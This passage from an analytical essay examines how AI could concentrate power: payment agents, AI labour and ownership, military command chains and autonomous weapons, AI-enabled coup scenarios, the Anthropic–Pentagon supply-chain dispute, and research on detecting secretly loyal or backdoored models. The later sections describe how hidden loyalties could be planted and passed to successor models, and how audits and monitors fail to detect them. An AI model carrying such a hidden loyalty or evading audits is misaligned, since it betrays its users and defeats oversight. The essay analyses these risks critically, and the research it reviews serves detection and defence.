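- In Maryland, a judge restricted access to personal data at the Treasury and two other agencies in March. An appeals court suspended that order in April and threw it out in August, by two votes to one.

By August 2025, DOGE staff could work with the systems again, and the New York order had become a set of conditions on training and vetting. These rulings governed access while the lawsuits continued, and none was a final judgment on whether the original access had been lawful.

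Lebryk's refusal delayed his superiors by a few days, until they found people who would cooperate. The lawsuits worked more slowly but achieved more, because they produced sworn statements about who had which permissions. None of this required advanced AI. If software had already been doing Lebryk's job, it would have needed its own reason to refuse, and whoever controlled its instructions could have removed that reason without putting anyone on leave.

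### Payments by AI agents

A company that wants an AI agent to send its payments may face few legal obstacles in the United States. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have adopted to govern wire transfers, a bank can generally treat an order as the customer's own if the bank verified it through a reasonable security procedure that both had agreed on. Software can hold the password or key used in that procedure. A requirement that two people approve a payment is usually a company policy or a bank's recommendation, so the company's managers can change it, although auditors may object.

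Consumer payments have moved in the same direction. In September 2025 OpenAI let American users of ChatGPT buy from certain shops inside a conversation, with the user confirming each purchase. The same month Google published a protocol that lets a user sign a *mandate* in advance, setting conditions such as a maximum price, so that an agent can later buy without the user present. Both schemes were for shopping, where the sums are small and card companies can reverse a charge, which cannot be done with a Fedwire transfer.

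A limit on each payment does little to protect large sums unless there is also a limit on the daily total. Suppose a company lets an agent send up to $1 million per payment without approval but sets no daily total. The agent could send the port's creditor $300 million in 300 payments in one morning. With a daily limit of $10 million, it would need 30 days, and the accountants would see the first payments the next morning. Anyone who can raise the limit controls the money, even if they never approve a payment.

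### Turning wealth into labour

Moving money quickly helps in a crisis. Ownership is a slower route to power, and it doesn't require breaking any rules. Rich people have always been able to hire staff, but the staff had to agree to the work and could quit. When rich people can buy AI labour directly, they can have a workforce without hiring people who might refuse or leave.

Suppose a skilled office worker costs $100,000 a year for 2,000 hours, or $50 an hour, and an AI agent can do an hour of the same work by processing two million tokens at an average price of $1 per million, or $2 an hour. Someone with $20 billion invested at 5 percent can spend $1 billion a year without touching the principal. That would pay for 10,000 workers or for 500 million hours of AI work. It would take 250,000 people to do that much work in a year, nearly three times the full-time staff of the Stasi.

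These prices are assumptions, and the most generous assumption is that the AI's work needs no checking. If a person has to spend three minutes checking each hour of it, that adds $2.50, and the total rises to $4.50. The same $1 billion then buys 222 million hours, still the work of about 111,000 people, but it also requires more than 5,500 human checkers, any of whom might object or talk to a reporter. Cheaper computing would increase the number of checkers, because the owner could afford more work that needed checking. The size of the human staff therefore depends mainly on how much the owner trusts the AI's output.

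*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by humans. The estimate combines trends in computing power, efficiency and model quality, any of which could slow down, and the growth starts from a small base. If the estimate is even roughly right, though, AI will provide more labour than any employer could get by hiring people.

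Renting computing power may not stay cheap. If AI can do $50 worth of work in an hour and chips are scarce, customers will bid the hourly price up from $2 towards $50. A rich person who rents computing power would then get little more for the money than an employer does today. The owner of the chips would still pay only the running cost and would keep the rest of the rent. Scarcity therefore makes ownership of the hardware more important. A renter can also lose access if the owner decides to stop supplying it, as Ukraine found with its satellite terminals.

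In 2026, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control most of the world's AI computing capacity, but they differ in how many people control them. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes at Google's parent company, Alphabet, through a special class of shares. At Meta, another large owner of AI computing capacity, Mark Zuckerberg alone holds a majority of the votes. Amazon and Microsoft have no controlling shareholder, and their managers answer to boards elected by investment funds and other shareholders. The three cloud companies also rent much of their capacity to customers, including frontier AI companies, so a chief executive could redirect less capacity on a given day than the company owns.

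### Competition, capital and labour

Competition may prevent owners from keeping most of the gains. A company that replaces $50 of human work with $2 of AI work makes a large profit only until its rivals do the same. The companies then undercut one another, prices fall towards $2, and customers get the benefit. Some historical evidence supports this. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations since 1948, and that most of the rest had gone to consumers.

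Owners as a group may still gain relative to workers even if no single company earns unusual profits. In the example, a worker used to receive $50 for the hour. Now the customer pays $2, and all of it goes to the owners of chips, data centres and power stations, so labour's share of the income from that work falls to zero. The former worker saves money as a customer but has lost the income. If the lower price leads customers to buy 25 times as much of the work, the owners together receive as much as the workers once did. If demand grows only tenfold, the owners receive $20 for every $50 of former wages, and customers keep a larger part of the benefit.

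Earlier machines didn't have this effect on the whole economy, because people moved to work that machines couldn't do and often earned more there. The disagreement is largely about whether such work will remain. If some essential tasks still require people, wages for those tasks could rise sharply. If AI can do everything a person can do at lower cost, competition between AI companies will make goods cheap, but no one will have a reason to pay wages.

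Even then, many people would own capital. The richest 1 percent of American households own about half of all household-held shares, but that group includes more than a million families, and pension funds with millions of members own shares too. So this argument gives good reason to expect more inequality, but much weaker reason to expect control by a handful of people. For that to happen, a few owners would have to become far richer than the rest, or hold votes out of proportion to their shares, as some founders already do.

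They would also need a government that respected their property, or the means to resist one that didn't. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia in October 2003, when armed agents boarded his plane at a Siberian airport and arrested him. The state broke up his oil company, and he spent ten years in prison.

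## Control of military decisions

The agents who arrested Khodorkovsky had weapons and an order to use them. Such an order usually passes through five stages: somebody decides, the next officer checks that the order is genuine, a lawyer reviews it, staff relay it to a unit, and the unit carries it out. People at every stage can in principle ask questions, work slowly or refuse, though they have the least freedom to do so in a nuclear launch.

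### Nuclear launch

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. He may consult his defence secretary and generals, but he doesn't have to, and neither they nor Congress can veto his decision. A military aide stays near him with a briefcase of prepared strike options. If sensors detected missiles on their way from Russia, which would take about half an hour to arrive, he might have less than ten minutes to choose an option.

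An officer at the Pentagon's command centre then reads out a challenge code, and the president answers from a card he carries. This exchange confirms only the president's identity. Military lawyers have already reviewed the prepared options, so legal review delays the order only if the president asks for an option that isn't in the briefcase. The command centre encodes his choice in a message of about 150 characters and sends it to the launch crews.

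In an underground launch centre for land-based missiles, two officers compare a launch order with codes from a safe, and both have to turn their keys at the same time. This follows the *two-person rule*, under which nobody may handle nuclear weapons or launch codes alone. The rule guards against a rogue officer or an impostor. It doesn't apply to the president, and the officers check that the order is authentic even if they disagree with it.

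Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who spent decades studying the system, explained that five crews share control of a squadron of 50 missiles and any two crews can launch it, so the missiles would still launch if the other three refused. He estimated that they would leave their silos about five minutes after the president's order, and nobody can call them back after that.

The best chance to object to a nuclear launch comes before the launch message goes out. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded US nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in 2017 that the military doesn't have to follow illegal orders. When a senator asked what would happen if a commander told the president he wasn't ready to proceed, Kehler said he didn't know exactly. The Air Force has discouraged questions from officers further down the chain. In 1973, Major Harold Hering, who was training as a launch officer,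 asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him.

AI could remove few human obstacles from the launch itself, because the system's designers had removed most of them by the 1970s. AI might matter more before the decision to launch. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. If software had assessed the alarm and drawn up the options for responding, a human leader would still have made the decision, but perhaps without anyone like Petrov to question the warning.

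Existing commitments mainly address machines launching nuclear weapons by themselves. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US provision carries no penalty, and the joint statement isn't a treaty. Neither requires more than one person to agree, so a president deciding alone would satisfy the joint statement.

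Nuclear weapons are also poorly suited to taking power at home, because a group cannot use them to occupy a port or a parliament. But they could deter other countries from intervening against a group that had already taken power.

### Conventional orders and targeting software

Conventional force takes many more people. The table follows an American order from top to bottom.

| Stage | Who handles it now | How they can hold it up | What AI could do |
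|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | The president, the defence secretary or a commander with delegated authority | Advisers can argue, resign or talk to the press | Write the options and predict the results |
| Authentication | Officers and communications staff at each headquarters | Ask for written confirmation | Check a cryptographic signature |
| Legal review | Military lawyers | Advise that the order is illegal, or ask for more evidence | Compare the order with the rules of engagement |
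| Relay | Planners and intelligence staff | Ask for clarification, plan slowly | Choose targets, routes and timings |
| Execution | Pilots, gun crews, infantry, mechanics | Refuse, hesitate or fail to turn up | Find and attack the target |

American service members must obey lawful orders, and a court can punish them for carrying out an obviously illegal one. But military courts presume that an order is lawful, so a soldier who refuses one risks punishment if a judge later disagrees. Military lawyers usually advise commanders and can't overrule them, and politicians can replace the lawyers. In February 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the most senior uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he didn't want lawyers who acted as roadblocks.

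Software has so far saved the most labour at the relay stage. The Maven Smart System, built by the company Palantir, shows satellite images, drone video and other data on one screen, marks possible targets and lets an officer pass them to a unit that can hit them. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University studied its use by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024). She reported that a targeting cell of about 20 people could match the output of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

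The comparison rests on exercises and on the corps's own account, and the two staffs may not have done quite the same jobs. A targeting specialist at the corps described a far smaller gain, telling Bloomberg in 2024 that he could get through 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That gain is too small by itself to explain Probasco's figure, so most of the reduction in staff probably comes from needing fewer people to gather, sort and pass on intelligence before anyone makes a decision.

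The corps also aimed to make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, including decisions not to strike. If all 20 people did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be enough to confirm that a target is a tank. According to Bloomberg, soldiers identified tanks correctly 84 percent of the time and the software about 60 percent, though newer models are probably better. But 72 seconds is hardly enough to ask why a person is on the target list. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972*, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that staff using a system called Lavender in Gaza often spent about 20 seconds on each person it marked as a suspected militant. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants.

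American doctrine is moving towards less human involvement in targeting. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes guidance that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. Under current practice, a human initiates each action. In the revision, the Pentagon anticipates systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous ones. A Pentagon official replied that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. The guidance and the official's reply can both be true, since the guidance's new chapter is about future systems.

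Maven does not fire weapons. A strike today would still need the planners and crews who were not in the Signal chat about Yemen, though perhaps far fewer planners. A smaller targeting staff would matter to a controlling group mainly because fewer people would know about an operation before it started.

### Weapons that need no soldier

An autonomous weapon would take away the last person who can refuse. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) explains the three categories that the Pentagon uses:

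- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An operator-supervised weapon can select and attack targets itself, but an operator watches and can stop it.
- An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets with no further action by an operator.

The same machine can fall into more than one of these categories. The American company Anduril's Altius drones can recognise targets and hunt in groups under a single operator. Anduril marketed them as operator-supervised, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final decision on each attack. A change of settings or procedure could remove that step without anyone building a new weapon. Ukrainian intelligence has described the Russian V2U drone as fully autonomous. The Israeli Harpy could find and destroy radar transmitters by itself in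 the early 1990s.

An illegal order is less likely to be refused or exposed when fewer people are needed to carry it out. Suppose a plan needs 200 soldiers, and each has a 1 percent chance of refusing or warning someone, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. With two drone operators instead, it is about 2 percent. One refusal rarely stops a whole unit, but one phone call to a legislator might ruin a plan that relies on surprise. Real soldiers don't decide independently, however. They watch each other, so refusals tend to come in groups or not at all.

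The American rules on autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, whose latest public version dates from January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions, and operators must be able to deactivate one that behaves in unintended ways. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before deployment. Some systems are exempt from this review, including supervised ones that defend ships or bases against sudden attack, and the deputy defence secretary can waive it in urgent cases.

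The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each shot, though many people think it does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* says that US policy doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. A human can meet the judgment requirement by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy the weapon, which may then operate without further control (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Just Security found no report that the United States has deployed an offensive weapon of this kind, and no official statement that it hasn't.

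The more serious gap for power concentration is that the directive mainly covers accidents, enemy interference and the law of war. It makes the people who authorise and operate a weapon responsible for using it lawfully. If the person giving the order is breaking the law, the safeguard depends on others in the chain of command. Soldiers' hesitation helped to save South Korea's National Assembly in 2024, but the directive doesn't require a weapon to delay or reject unlawful orders.

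The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version had appeared publicly by early December. The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, which it defines as the succession of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". That definition would help if the updated directive applied it to unlawful orders from a president. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a different change, treating targeting software as part of the weapon. Otherwise a drone might pass every review without anyone reviewing the software that chooses its targets.

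The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers under the directive. Oversight inside the department looks thin, however. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, but the division that teaches the principles had filled only three of its ten posts.

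The department is preparing to use autonomous systems on a larger scale. Reuters reports in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* that Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, to be led by a four-star officer. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) notes that the command is still a concept, with a target date of October 2027, and that the department seems to want to add autonomous systems to the existing services rather than replace those services. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported further planning deadlines on 2 December. If the systems were spread across several services, a plotter would have to win over more commanders than if they were all under one.

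### Military routes to a coup

Davidson and colleagues use the term *AI-enabled coup* for a small group's illegitimate seizure of state power, with AI doing work that formerly needed many human supporters. They describe several ways such a group could get enough armed force.

The simplest scenario starts with a president who already commands the army. During a crisis with a rival country, the military hurriedly buys robots to replace soldiers. The president insists that as commander-in-chief he must be able to rely on them, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the president. Nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots carry out an illegal order. This requires no hacking, and most of the people involved may have had respectable reasons for what they did.

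Other routes depend on having better AI than everyone else. A group with exclusive access to such AI could hack and take control of the military's autonomous weapons. It could also use AI and robots to design and build new weapons, without engineers or factory workers who might raise the alarm. Someone building a military system could also plant a hidden loyalty in it. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 about AI that surpasses the best human experts in weapons design, planning and hacking, which they stressed was far beyond the systems of the time.

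They also argue that a plotter wouldn't need the whole army. Some coups have succeeded with a few battalions, typically of several hundred soldiers each, because the plotters kept other forces from intervening. This fits the coordination game, in which officers wait when they are unsure of the outcome.

The claim that a plotter could use drones instead of soldiers seems right about the first night of a coup but weaker about the following weeks, because drones need bases and people to maintain them. In 2011 the US Air Force estimated that it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. Small drones need fewer people each, but they run out of power quickly. If each one flies for 30 minutes and then needs an hour on the ground, keeping 500 over a capital at all times would take 1,500 drones and 1,000 launches an hour. If one technician can prepare ten drones an hour for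 relaunch, the plotter would need 100 technicians at work at any moment, or 300 in three shifts. Any of them could leave, and whoever runs the base could switch off the electricity.

Robots might eventually do that work too. The force would still depend on the people who make spare parts, run the power grid and operate satellites, as Ukraine's trouble with its satellite terminals illustrates. A coup that lasts one night can use fuel and ammunition already in storage, but a force that has to control a hostile country for a year needs supplies and services from much of the economy. AI would then have to replace or control the people who work in that economy as well.

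Legitimacy also matters, because people who reject a new government may stop it from controlling the country even after it has taken the capital. Myanmar's army took the capital with little trouble in February 2021, using human soldiers. Doctors, teachers, railway workers and bank staff then went on strike, armed resistance followed, and years later the army still didn't control large parts of the country. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI workers could make strikes ineffective. They might, but only in jobs that the new rulers had already automated or could automate quickly, and foreign governments could still freeze the country's money abroad.

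The size of a country and its military also affects how hard it is to seize power by force. A few battalions can surround every important building in a small capital. The United States has about 1.3 million active-duty troops at hundreds of bases. Each state's governor normally commands its National Guard, although a president can take control of those units.

These obstacles affect some routes more than others. A company executive who built a secret army would need land, factories and power, and would have no legal claim to anyone's obedience. A sitting president already has the bases and supply lines, and many people will assume his orders are lawful until a court rules otherwise. He would need the machines only for tasks that soldiers refused to do. The president's route therefore looks the most plausible of those Davidson and colleagues describe, and it also requires the least advanced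 AI.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the question of who sets the limits on military AI reached the courts. The Pentagon began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. That September it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's later court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

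Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained both limits in a statement on 26 February 2026. He thought current AI wasn't reliable enough for weapons with no human involvement, although he accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary for defence. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

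The Pentagon said it didn't want to do either of these things, but it objected to a contractor adding conditions of its own. In its view, Congress, the courts and the department's own rules determine what the military may do. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the account in a later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the "all lawful uses" term, which Anthropic refused to do.

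The government went much further than ending the contract. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records that on 27 February Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Hegseth then had the department designate the company a *supply-chain risk*, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its systems. He also moved to bar defence contractors from working with Anthropic. That night, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified use. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons, while accepting the "all lawful purposes" wording.

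The department relied on two different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts:

- In California, a federal judge ruled on 27 August 2026 that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. The law in question concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system. The judge struck down that designation and permanently barred the government from enforcing it.
- In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The second law covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product.

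Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how both rulings can stand. The appeals court read the broader law as not requiring the government to show that a supplier is hostile. Anthropic's training of Claude could restrict military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. The majority agreed that the Pentagon had skipped legally required steps but held that this did not change the outcome.

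According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges thought the case depended on what Anthropic does, whatever its reasons, though they had no reason to doubt its "noble intentions". The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies may still buy it.

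On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that a law aimed at hostile foreigners now reached almost every government contractor, and that the majority had ignored evidence of retaliation. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, was among those who supported the request (Foretek 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

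Amodei is unelected, and the Pentagon has reason to worry that a company whose software is used throughout military planning could gain the kind of influence that Elon Musk had over Ukraine's front line. The June memorandum orders agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that the military depends on. This rule seems sensible whatever one thinks of Anthropic, because commanders need to know before an operation what the software will do. But Anthropic had put its two limits in writing, and the government was free to buy from someone else. A restriction that the customer knows about in advance is much less dangerous than a supplier's ability to shut off the software during a battle.

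The opposite worry is that "all lawful uses" lets the government judge whether its own conduct is lawful. Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, and Trump has already told it to. The limits on buying personal data are loose, and a court may take years to rule on a secret programme. The June memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance, but the officials who enforce it answer to the president. If an AI model has replaced analysts who might have objected to spying on the opposition, a restriction built into that model may be one of the few remaining barriers to such spying.

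The appeals court's reasoning makes it harder for suppliers to offer such restrictions. A company that trained its model to refuse to help with a coup would also be building in a restriction that its customer might not want. There would be no dispute if the Pentagon asked for that refusal, but a supplier that adds it without being asked now risks the same label as Anthropic.

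## Whose orders AI systems follow

A supplier that wants its model to refuse unlawful orders has to build that refusal in. Unlike a soldier, who has his own idea of the law, an AI system has only its developers' training and its operators' instructions to go on. Davidson and colleagues describe three conditions under which a few people could exploit this. *Singular loyalty* means that an AI system is openly built to obey one leader or a small group, even over the law and institutions. *Secret loyalty* means that a system appears to serve its stated users but is covertly disposed to serve one person or group. *Exclusive access* means that only a few people can use the most capable AI systems.

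| | Singular loyalty | Secret loyalty | Exclusive access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could bring it about | Heads of state, military leaders, chief executives | Above all, executives of a frontier AI company, but also officials, senior employees and foreign states | Company executives, or a government that centralises AI development |
| What it requires | Authority to set the rules, and AI in jobs that people used to do | Control over training, few human witnesses, and later use of the model in important institutions | A long lead over rivals, or a policy of keeping the best models inside |
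| What would reveal it | Published rules, contracts, staff who object | Audits of the model, its training data and code, or an insider who talks | Comparing what a company runs internally with what it sells |
| How it strengthens the other two | Obedient AI staff can build in secret loyalties, and they replace people who had access | A model can help its hidden principal fully and everyone else badly | Leaders get better advice on securing loyal systems, and auditors fall behind |

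### Open obedience

Leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient systems. In a hypothetical example from Davidson and colleagues, an AI company trains a system to replace its senior engineers and follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want to add ethical limits, but management rejects them, arguing that they would hurt productivity. The system will then carry out orders that are wrong but legal, which might include an order to give the next model a secret loyalty.

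In another example, a popular president openly has AI systems throughout the executive branch prioritize his directives, with only minimal checks on legality. The press protests and officials resign, but a court lets him continue.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, suggests that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny might deal with open loyalties. That seems about right for a company whose customers can leave. It is less convincing for a president, because the executive branch has no competitor that citizens can switch to, and the officials who resigned were among the people best placed to object.

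It is also hard to say what an AI system should obey instead. Laws, orders, professional norms and ordinary morality often conflict, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what is legal. Davidson and colleagues concede that rules strict enough to reliably prevent coups might make the systems much less useful for other work.

### Hidden loyalty

*AI Integrity* (2026) lists four kinds of actor that might tamper with a model's loyalties: foreign states, insiders, terrorists and misaligned AI systems. It rates states as the most capable and describes insiders as limited by their own access and expertise. That description fits a disgruntled engineer, but chief executives can grant themselves access and give orders to people who have the expertise, which is why Davidson and colleagues consider executives the greater danger.

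"AI-Enabled Coups", published in April 2025, argued that an executive would still have needed a lot of help to give a prominent model a secret loyalty. The technical work was so extensive that somebody would probably have noticed. The staff were therefore the safeguard, as they were at the US Treasury and in Seoul.

Since then, AI systems have taken over much of that staff's work. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that by November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. In August the company had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time. Its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' sessions each week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that human reviewers at Anthropic see about 0.0001 percent of agent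 activity, or less.

That figure may be less alarming than it sounds, since most sessions are presumably routine and the monitors are supposed to pick out the worrying ones. People still set the broad research directions and decide which models to release, but almost all the checking now depends on the monitors, which are AI models too. Davidson and colleagues fear that an executive could order one generation of AI to make the next secretly loyal to the executive, and that each generation could pass on this loyalty until an army buys one of the models. Cotra says a government that relied on AI loyal to a company's chief executive would be like one staffed entirely by foreign double agents.

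An AI model can also act as if it were loyal to someone without anyone having intended it. The position paper mentions a widely used model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This appears to be xAI's Grok 4, which users found searching for Elon Musk's opinions in July 2025. They noticed quickly because Grok displayed its searches. xAI said the model had inferred, because it knew who made it, that it should find out what the company or Musk thought.

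### Access for a few people

To take control through exclusive access, a group needs to be the only one with access to AI that is much better than any other at planning, hacking or designing weapons. The army and the civil service don't have to be using AI systems.

Davidson and colleagues expect access to frontier AI to narrow. The number of frontier companies could fall as costs rise, as one company pulls ahead by automating its research, or as a government merges the projects. Within a company, a chief executive could demand an unrestricted, unmonitored version, arguing that it would make him more productive or reduce legal liability. Researchers currently need good models to do their jobs, but once AI does the research, the company has less reason to give anyone else access.

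Outsiders would struggle to find out whose orders a company's AI systems follow. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI companies' most capable systems are now the ones they use internally, and each company decides what to disclose about them, when to disclose it and which measures to use.

Davidson and colleagues combine all three conditions in a story set in 2030. The US government puts frontier AI development under one authority, whose head gradually replaces his researchers with AI that obeys only him. His private AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Outside testers find nothing, because nobody else has AI capable of examining his. The military buys the systems, and he then sends robots to surround the White House.

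Most of this scenario depends on there being a single AI project. While three companies are within months of one another in AI development, a government can use one company's model to check another's for secret loyalties. If one company's lead becomes large enough, that check fails, and secret loyalties become much easier to conceal.

### How well auditors find planted aims

Researchers study hidden dispositions by creating models that have them and then testing whether other people can find them. This work began with *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. The researchers made language models that behaved badly only in particular circumstances, then gave them the standard safety training of the time. The bad behaviour survived, especially in the largest models, and one kind of training made it harder to find.

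Other researchers soon found that a simple measurement of a model's internal activity could detect these sleeper agents. Lamerton and Roger (2026) point out in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that it is still unknown whether this would work on a model trained to defeat such tests.

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the aim was. Anthropic reported that three teams found the aim, using behavioural tests, analysis of the model's internals and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find it.

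*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a January 2026 test of Anthropic's actual pre-release procedure on five models. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to hide it, and two were harmless. A human auditor working with an AI agent sorted all five correctly within two hours. Working alone, the agent caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but averaging its scores over thousands of transcripts obscured that evidence. The human found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

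Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) have since tested automated investigators on a larger scale. For *AuditBench*, they built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, ranging from flattery to secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times and could make ten guesses each time. A run counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was correct. By this generous standard, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0 percent with the best additional tool. But the investigator was a small model, and a stronger one might do better. The study also found that a tool could turn up the right evidence and still not help, because the investigator ignored the evidence or mistook it for noise.

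Lamerton and Roger's experiment is closest to the loyalty a plotter would want. They trained small open models to favour one politician by encouraging users to take extreme action on that politician's behalf. In the right circumstances the models did so about 70 percent of the time, and otherwise almost never. The researchers then varied what the auditors knew:

- Auditors who knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty never detected it with any of five simple techniques.
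- Auditors who also knew the circumstances, but not the politician, still had a detection rate of zero.
- Auditors who knew the politician did better, but the best technique worked only 17 percent of the time and most did worse.
- When an automated auditor knew everything, the three main trained models showed the behaviour in 40 to 50 percent of its conversations. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of conversations before any such training, so the questions themselves were producing some of the evidence.

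Checking the training data worked better. An AI model reading samples of it could pick out many of the harmful examples. The models tested were small and had a narrow loyalty, so the rates could be higher or lower for frontier models.

Few people could arrange for a frontier model to be secretly loyal to them, so an auditor can test for loyalty to each of them by name. But the most useful evidence is the training data, which belongs to the company that built the model. If the suspect is the company's chief executive, he or she can decide what the auditors see.

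Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that auditing games of this kind don't strongly support companies' claims that their alignment tests are reliable. One reason for doubt is that researchers choose the aim they plant in the model, and an aim that nobody planted might be subtler. Pistillo and colleagues cite a more direct failure, in which standard tests could not distinguish publicly released models from ones that researchers had deliberately misaligned, including one called Hacker-Opus.

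### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave, and use them in training. In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that seizures of power have always needed. Claude should refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the method is fair, whether courts, elections and the press can still check that power, and whether the people involved are acting openly. The constitution lists helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy among the few things Claude must never do.

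The list restricts Claude's own actions but doesn't require it to actively stop coups. If someone steals the model or trains it without authority, Anthropic wants Claude to stop helping and become passive, without lying, sabotaging work or resisting being shut down. Anthropic has a good reason for this, since an AI system that fights anyone it considers illegitimate would be very dangerous if its judgement were poor. But, as mentioned earlier, systems that do nothing during a crisis can favour whoever moves first.

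OpenAI's Model Spec, in its versions from late 2025, relies more on a ranking of instructions. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the businesses that build on its models, then those of users, so a customer cannot order a model to break the highest-ranked rules. The spec's general principles also commit OpenAI to not letting anyone use its models for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic processes. These principles rule out much of what a ruler would want AI to do after a coup, but they give a model less guidance while two officials each claim to be in charge.

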